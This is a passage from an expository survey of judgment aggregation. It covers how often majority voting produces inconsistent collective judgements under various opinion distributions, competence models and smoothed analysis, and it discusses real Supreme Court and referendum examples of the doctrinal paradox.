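Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that their theorem holds without flexibility. A key step in their proof for yes-or-no agendas uses the fact that either some voter can change one answer without changing the others, or a parity requirement links the answers. They have no counterpart to this fact for issues with three or more possible answers. The simplest agenda they cannot handle has three issues with possible answers 0, 1 and 2, and excludes every combination whose sum is a multiple of three. Any two answers then rule out exactly one answer to the third issue, leaving the voter a choice between the other two.

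## How the answer changes with the distribution of opinions

A rule's inconsistency index depends on how often each profile occurs. Most of the figures so far assume impartial culture, under which all profiles of consistent voters are equally likely. Few real groups fit this assumption, since judges hear the same evidence and voters read the same news. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, notes that the assumption is much criticised but that no alternative is widely accepted.

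Nehama replies that a lower bound proved under impartial culture carries over in weaker form to distributions that are not too far from it. How far they can be depends on the size of the group, because the condition concerns the probability of whole profiles. Suppose each judge holds 111 with probability 0.26, 100 and 010 with probability 0.25 each, and 000 with probability 0.24. The probability of a profile falls most, relative to impartial culture, when everybody holds 000. With eleven judges, the ratio of that profile's probability to its probability under impartial culture is 0.96¹¹, or 64 per cent, so a lower bound of 0.2 on the index becomes 0.13. The ratio falls to 1.6 per cent with 101 judges and to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ with 1,001 judges, which makes the bound worthless.

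The reply therefore works for committees but not for electorates whose members all lean slightly one way. It also works for a group of any size if some of its cases resemble impartial culture. If a tenth of a court's cases do, every lower bound keeps at least a tenth of its value, whatever happens in the other cases.

### Small shifts in opinion

List still assumes that voters' opinions are drawn independently from the same distribution, but lets the four possible opinions on the contract agenda have any probabilities. The table gives the probability that majority voting produces inconsistent judgements.

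| Probabilities of 111, 100, 010, 000 | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25% |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 9.8% | 23.7% | 33.6% | 54.3% | 100% |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 11.3% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.24, 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 | 9.7% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 19.0% | 0% |
| 0.49, 0.20, 0.20, 0.11 | 11.8% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% | 100% |
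| 0.51, 0.20, 0.20, 0.09 | 12.2% | 34.3% | 42.0% | 26.3% | 0% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 | 13.2% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 0.08% | 0% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 21.6% | 61.9% | 99.9% | ≈100% | 100% |

The limits follow from the law of large numbers. In a large group, the share of voters who hold each opinion is close to its probability, so the condition for a contradiction in a single profile becomes a condition on the probabilities. If a voter accepts each premise with probability above one half but accepts both (111) with probability below one half, the chance of a contradiction tends to 1. It tends to 0 if the probability of accepting one of the premises is below one half, or if the probability of 111 is above one half. Impartial culture lies exactly on the boundary, so an arbitrarily small shift can make the index tend to either 0 or 1.

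The limits are a poor guide to results in a court of ordinary size. With eleven voters, every row of the table lies between 21 and 62 per cent, and the distribution whose limit is 0.08 per cent gives a worse result than impartial culture.

When we have no idea which probabilities apply, one option is to assume *impartial anonymous culture*, which makes every possible division of the voters among the four opinions equally likely. The published version of List's paper, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), also considers this assumption. In a large group, it amounts to treating all sets of four probabilities as equally likely. By symmetry, both premises then have majority support in a quarter of cases. In half of these, more than half the voters hold 111, so there is no contradiction. The other half, an eighth of all cases, are contradictory, so the index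 tends to 12.5 per cent, half its value under impartial culture.

### Voters who are usually right

One way to choose the probabilities is to assume that the questions have true answers and that voters tend to find them. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge a single question independently, each with the same probability above one half of being right, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. List applies this idea to each premise separately. Let p be the probability that a voter is right about a premise, and assume that being right about one premise is independent of being right about the other.

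If both premises are true, each has expected support p, but a judge accepts both with probability only p². So when p is between one half and about 0.707 (the square root of one half), the chance of a contradiction tends to 1 as the group grows. Above 0.707 it tends to 0. It also tends to 0 whenever a premise is false, because the majority then rejects both that premise and liability. With k true premises, the competence a large group needs to avoid a contradiction rises to the kth root of one half, which is 0.79 for three premises and 0.93 for ten.

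Suppose one of three candidates is the right choice, and voters are slightly more likely to rank that candidate first than either of the others, with probabilities of, say, 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. List shows that, in a natural model of how voters fill in the rest of their rankings, the probability of a cycle tends to 0 as the group grows. By contrast, on the contract agenda, a competence of 0.51 makes a contradiction almost certain in a large enough group if both premises are true.

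We can use the same model to calculate which of the consistent procedures gives the correct verdict more often. The table below gives the probability of a correct verdict on liability when p is 0.6.

| True premises | Premise-based, 3 judges | Conclusion-based, 3 judges | Premise-based, 101 judges | Conclusion-based, 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 30% | 96% | 0.2% |
| One | 77% | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |
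| Neither | 88% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The premise-based procedure is better at recognising that a defendant is liable, and the conclusion-based procedure is better at clearing one who is not. In a large court, the first advantage is huge and the second is small. But if the judges' competence is above 0.707, the difference disappears as the court grows. The two procedures also disagree much less often if judges who are right about one premise strongly tend to be right about the other. If each judge is right about both or about neither, the procedures always agree.

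A verdict can also be right by accident. A judge who wrongly rejects a valid contract and wrongly finds a breach still votes correctly against liability. Bovens and Rabinowicz, whose work List extends, therefore ask how often a court is right for the right reasons. The conclusion-based procedure meets this standard only when a majority of judges are each right about both premises. At p = 0.6, a single judge is right about both with probability 0.36, so among 101 judges such a majority exists only 0.2 per cent of the time, whichever premises are true. The premise-based procedure is never worse by this standard.

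*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the two procedures with a third, under which the defendant is liable if the judges who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the contract and also outnumber those who reject the breach. It proves that if wrongly finding liability and wrongly denying it are equally bad, the premise-based procedure is the best of the three for every odd number of judges and every p above one half. If the two errors have different weights, any of the three can be best.

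In a court of three, the weights matter when the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures differ, which happens only when the judges hold 111, 100 and 010 in some order. At p = 0.6, this profile is 1.5 times as likely when both premises are true as when only one is. If those two situations are equally common and no others arise, the court should find liability on this profile unless it considers a wrongful finding of liability more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

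### Voters who lean in different directions

List assumes that all voters draw their opinions from the same distribution. Liu and Xia drop this assumption by using *smoothed analysis*, a method from the study of algorithms that Xia had already adapted to voting. They permit a set of distributions that each give every opinion at least some minimum probability. An imaginary adversary assigns one of these distributions to each voter to make a contradiction as likely as possible, and the voters then draw their opinions independently. The adversary can therefore coordinate the voters' leanings in any way, but not the random variation around them.

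Liu and Xia's theorem applies to agendas with any number of premises and one conclusion, and to rules with any fixed threshold for each issue. As the number of voters, n, grows, the adversary's best result follows one of four patterns.

| Highest probability of a contradiction | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Zero | No profile of n voters produces a contradiction |
| Exponentially small in n | Contradictions exist, but every average of permitted distributions gives consistent answers, however exact ties are broken |
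| Of order 1/√n | Neither of the above holds, and the conclusion merely repeats or denies one premise, with matching thresholds |
| Bounded away from zero | All other cases |

The third pattern is a special case in which the conclusion repeats a premise. The group can then contradict itself only by breaking a tie one way on the premise and the other way on the conclusion, and exact ties have a probability of order 1/√n. For the contract agenda under majority voting, the result depends on whether the adversary can find a dangerous average. If every voter holds 111 with probability 0.64 or 0.70 and divides the rest equally, no such average exists, and contradictions soon become negligible as the group grows.

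But combining groups of voters can produce inconsistent majorities even when each group alone would almost always be consistent. Let each voter favour one opinion, holding it with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If all voters favour the same opinion, a large court almost always adopts it. If a third favour 111, a third 100 and a third 010, the opinions of the original three judges, then expected support is 60 per cent for each premise but only 30 per cent for liability. A large court will then almost always accept both premises and reject liability, which is inconsistent.

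Liu and Xia also consider a helper who tries to make contradictions as rare as possible. The same four patterns occur, but one safe average is now enough for the exponential rate. Xia had found only two possibilities for rankings under similar assumptions: the worst-case probability of a Condorcet cycle either falls exponentially or does not vanish.

### Why the robustness theorems still hold

Some of these results seem to conflict with the theorems of the previous section. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, majority voting among 1,001 voters gives inconsistent judgements on fewer than one profile in a thousand. It is also exactly independent and gives every voter equal power. Yet by Alekseev and Filmus's theorem, which covers this distribution, a nearly consistent independent rule must be close to an exactly consistent one. On the contract agenda, the only exactly consistent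 independent rules are oligarchies and rules that always reject liability and at least one premise.

Majority voting is close to such a rule. The theorem measures distance under the same distribution as the index, and here each premise has expected support of 75 per cent and liability has 55 per cent. The court therefore returns 111 on more than 99.9 per cent of profiles, so it rarely differs from the rule that always returns 111, which is the oligarchy with no members.

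The same thing happens whenever voters draw their opinions independently from one distribution. In a large group, the majority answer on an issue is almost always the same unless expected support is exactly one half. If expected support is exactly one half for the contract and 30 per cent for the breach, the court still decides the contract by majority but almost always rejects the breach and liability. That rule is also nearly consistent, and it is close to an exactly consistent rule that always rejects the breach and liability and decides the contract by majority.

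Changing the threshold can have the same effect. Under the probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the court of 1,001 contradicts itself in 99.9 per cent of profiles, because it accepts both premises but only 30 per cent of voters favour liability. If it requires more than a quarter of the votes for liability instead of more than half, contradictions fall to about 0.2 per cent. The new rule is still independent, and it too almost always returns 111.

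There is a good case that closeness to a constant rule is not a fair test. Majority voting and the rule that always returns 111 agree only as long as opinion stays where it is. If support for the contract fell to 40 per cent, majority voting would reject the contract and clear the defendant, while the constant rule would still find liability. Similarly, an election is not trivial just because polls predict the winner. Dietrich and List treat consistency and truth-tracking as separate challenges, and a constant rule meets the first perfectly while ignoring all evidence about what is true.

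The defence is that the index also ignores hypothetical changes of opinion. Majority voting has a low index only because the profiles on which it fails are rare, so it seems fair to give equally little weight to the profiles on which it differs from a constant. In this example the two sets of profiles are nearly the same, because when liability falls just short of a majority among 1,001 voters, both premises still pass easily. The vote changes the outcome on 0.08 per cent of profiles, and nearly all of those outcomes are contradictory.

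This defence seems right if a group repeatedly faces decisions with the same distribution of opinions, because the group would lose almost nothing by adopting the constant rule. The defence is much weaker for a court, whose cases differ.

### Voters who see the same evidence

Suppose each of the four consistent opinions is true in a quarter of cases. In every case, each judge independently holds the true opinion with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. A single judge then holds each opinion a quarter of the time, as under impartial culture, but votes are correlated across cases because the judges all respond to the same facts.

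With 101 judges, majority voting gives a contradictory result in about one case in 300,000, compared with one in four under impartial culture. It is no longer close to a constant rule, since it returns each of the four opinions about equally often. It is not close to a dictatorship either, because any given judge disagrees with the majority's result in 30 per cent of cases. Larger oligarchies are further from majority voting than a dictatorship is, and rules that always reject a premise differ from it in at least about half of all cases. Adding judges makes contradictions rarer but leaves these distances almost unchanged.

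So an exactly independent and almost perfectly consistent rule can stay far from every exact rule when votes are correlated. The robustness theorems assume that voters draw their opinions independently, and this example shows that they need that assumption. Within each kind of case the theorems still apply and majority voting is close to a constant, but the constant differs from one kind of case to another, as one would want in a court.

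Correlation does not always reduce inconsistency. In the example, most judges get the whole case right. If they are instead right about each premise separately with probability 0.6, a large court almost always contradicts itself when both premises are true, and the overall index returns to about one quarter. Votes are also correlated under impartial anonymous culture, where the index tends to one eighth. Liu and Xia leave open whether one can prove impossibility theorems for their model, in which leanings are coordinated but the remaining variation is independent.

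### How often real groups meet the paradox

There is little evidence from real groups, which Liu and Xia attribute to a lack of data, since many classic applications, such as court cases, are infrequent and confidential. The best-studied group is the United States Supreme Court, whose members publish their reasons. Cohen (2010), in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, reports that scholars had found roughly twenty paradoxes in the court's history, and adds eleven of a kind they had overlooked or misclassified.

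In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a former coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. The company argued that the law took its property without compensation and that the law violated due process. Either violation would make the law unconstitutional.

| | Unlawful taking? | Due process violation? | Unconstitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and three others | yes | no | yes |
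| Kennedy | no | yes | yes |
| Breyer and three others | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (5–4) | no (8–1) | yes (5–4) |

The company won the case although it lost on both of its arguments. Cohen's additional cases seem to raise only one issue, such as whether an earlier decision covers the new facts, but some justices also ask whether to overrule that decision. One majority may hold that the precedent applies and another that it should stand, while only a minority holds both views and would follow it. A single justice willing to overrule a precedent can therefore reverse the outcome.

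According to *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, these decisions are also ambiguous precedents and hard to follow, because a majority of the justices rejects each possible rationale for the judgment. Hitt (2019), in *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court*, tracks such "unreasoned judgments" from 1946 to 2010 and describes the court as moving away from them.

The count of about thirty known cases does not show that the paradox is rarer than impartial culture predicts, which is that a court of nine would contradict itself in a fifth of all cases with two premises. Nobody knows how many of the court's cases had the right structure. Many paradoxes may also be hidden, because the justices vote on the outcome and scholars have to infer their views on each issue from the written opinions. Even in *Eastern Enterprises*, O'Connor's group said it did not need to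 decide the due process claim, and its "no" in the table rests on remarks made in passing.

For large electorates, List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California. Voters accepted two of three related environmental proposals and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 per cent of the voters sampled had supported that combination. There was no formal contradiction, because the ballot didn't include a conclusion that depended on the three answers. If it had also asked whether to adopt that exact package, the package would presumably have lost. List contrasts this with the lack of confirmed cycles in real elections. The contrast fits the prediction that slightly competent voters avoid cycles more easily than contradictions, but List calls both pieces of evidence anecdotal.
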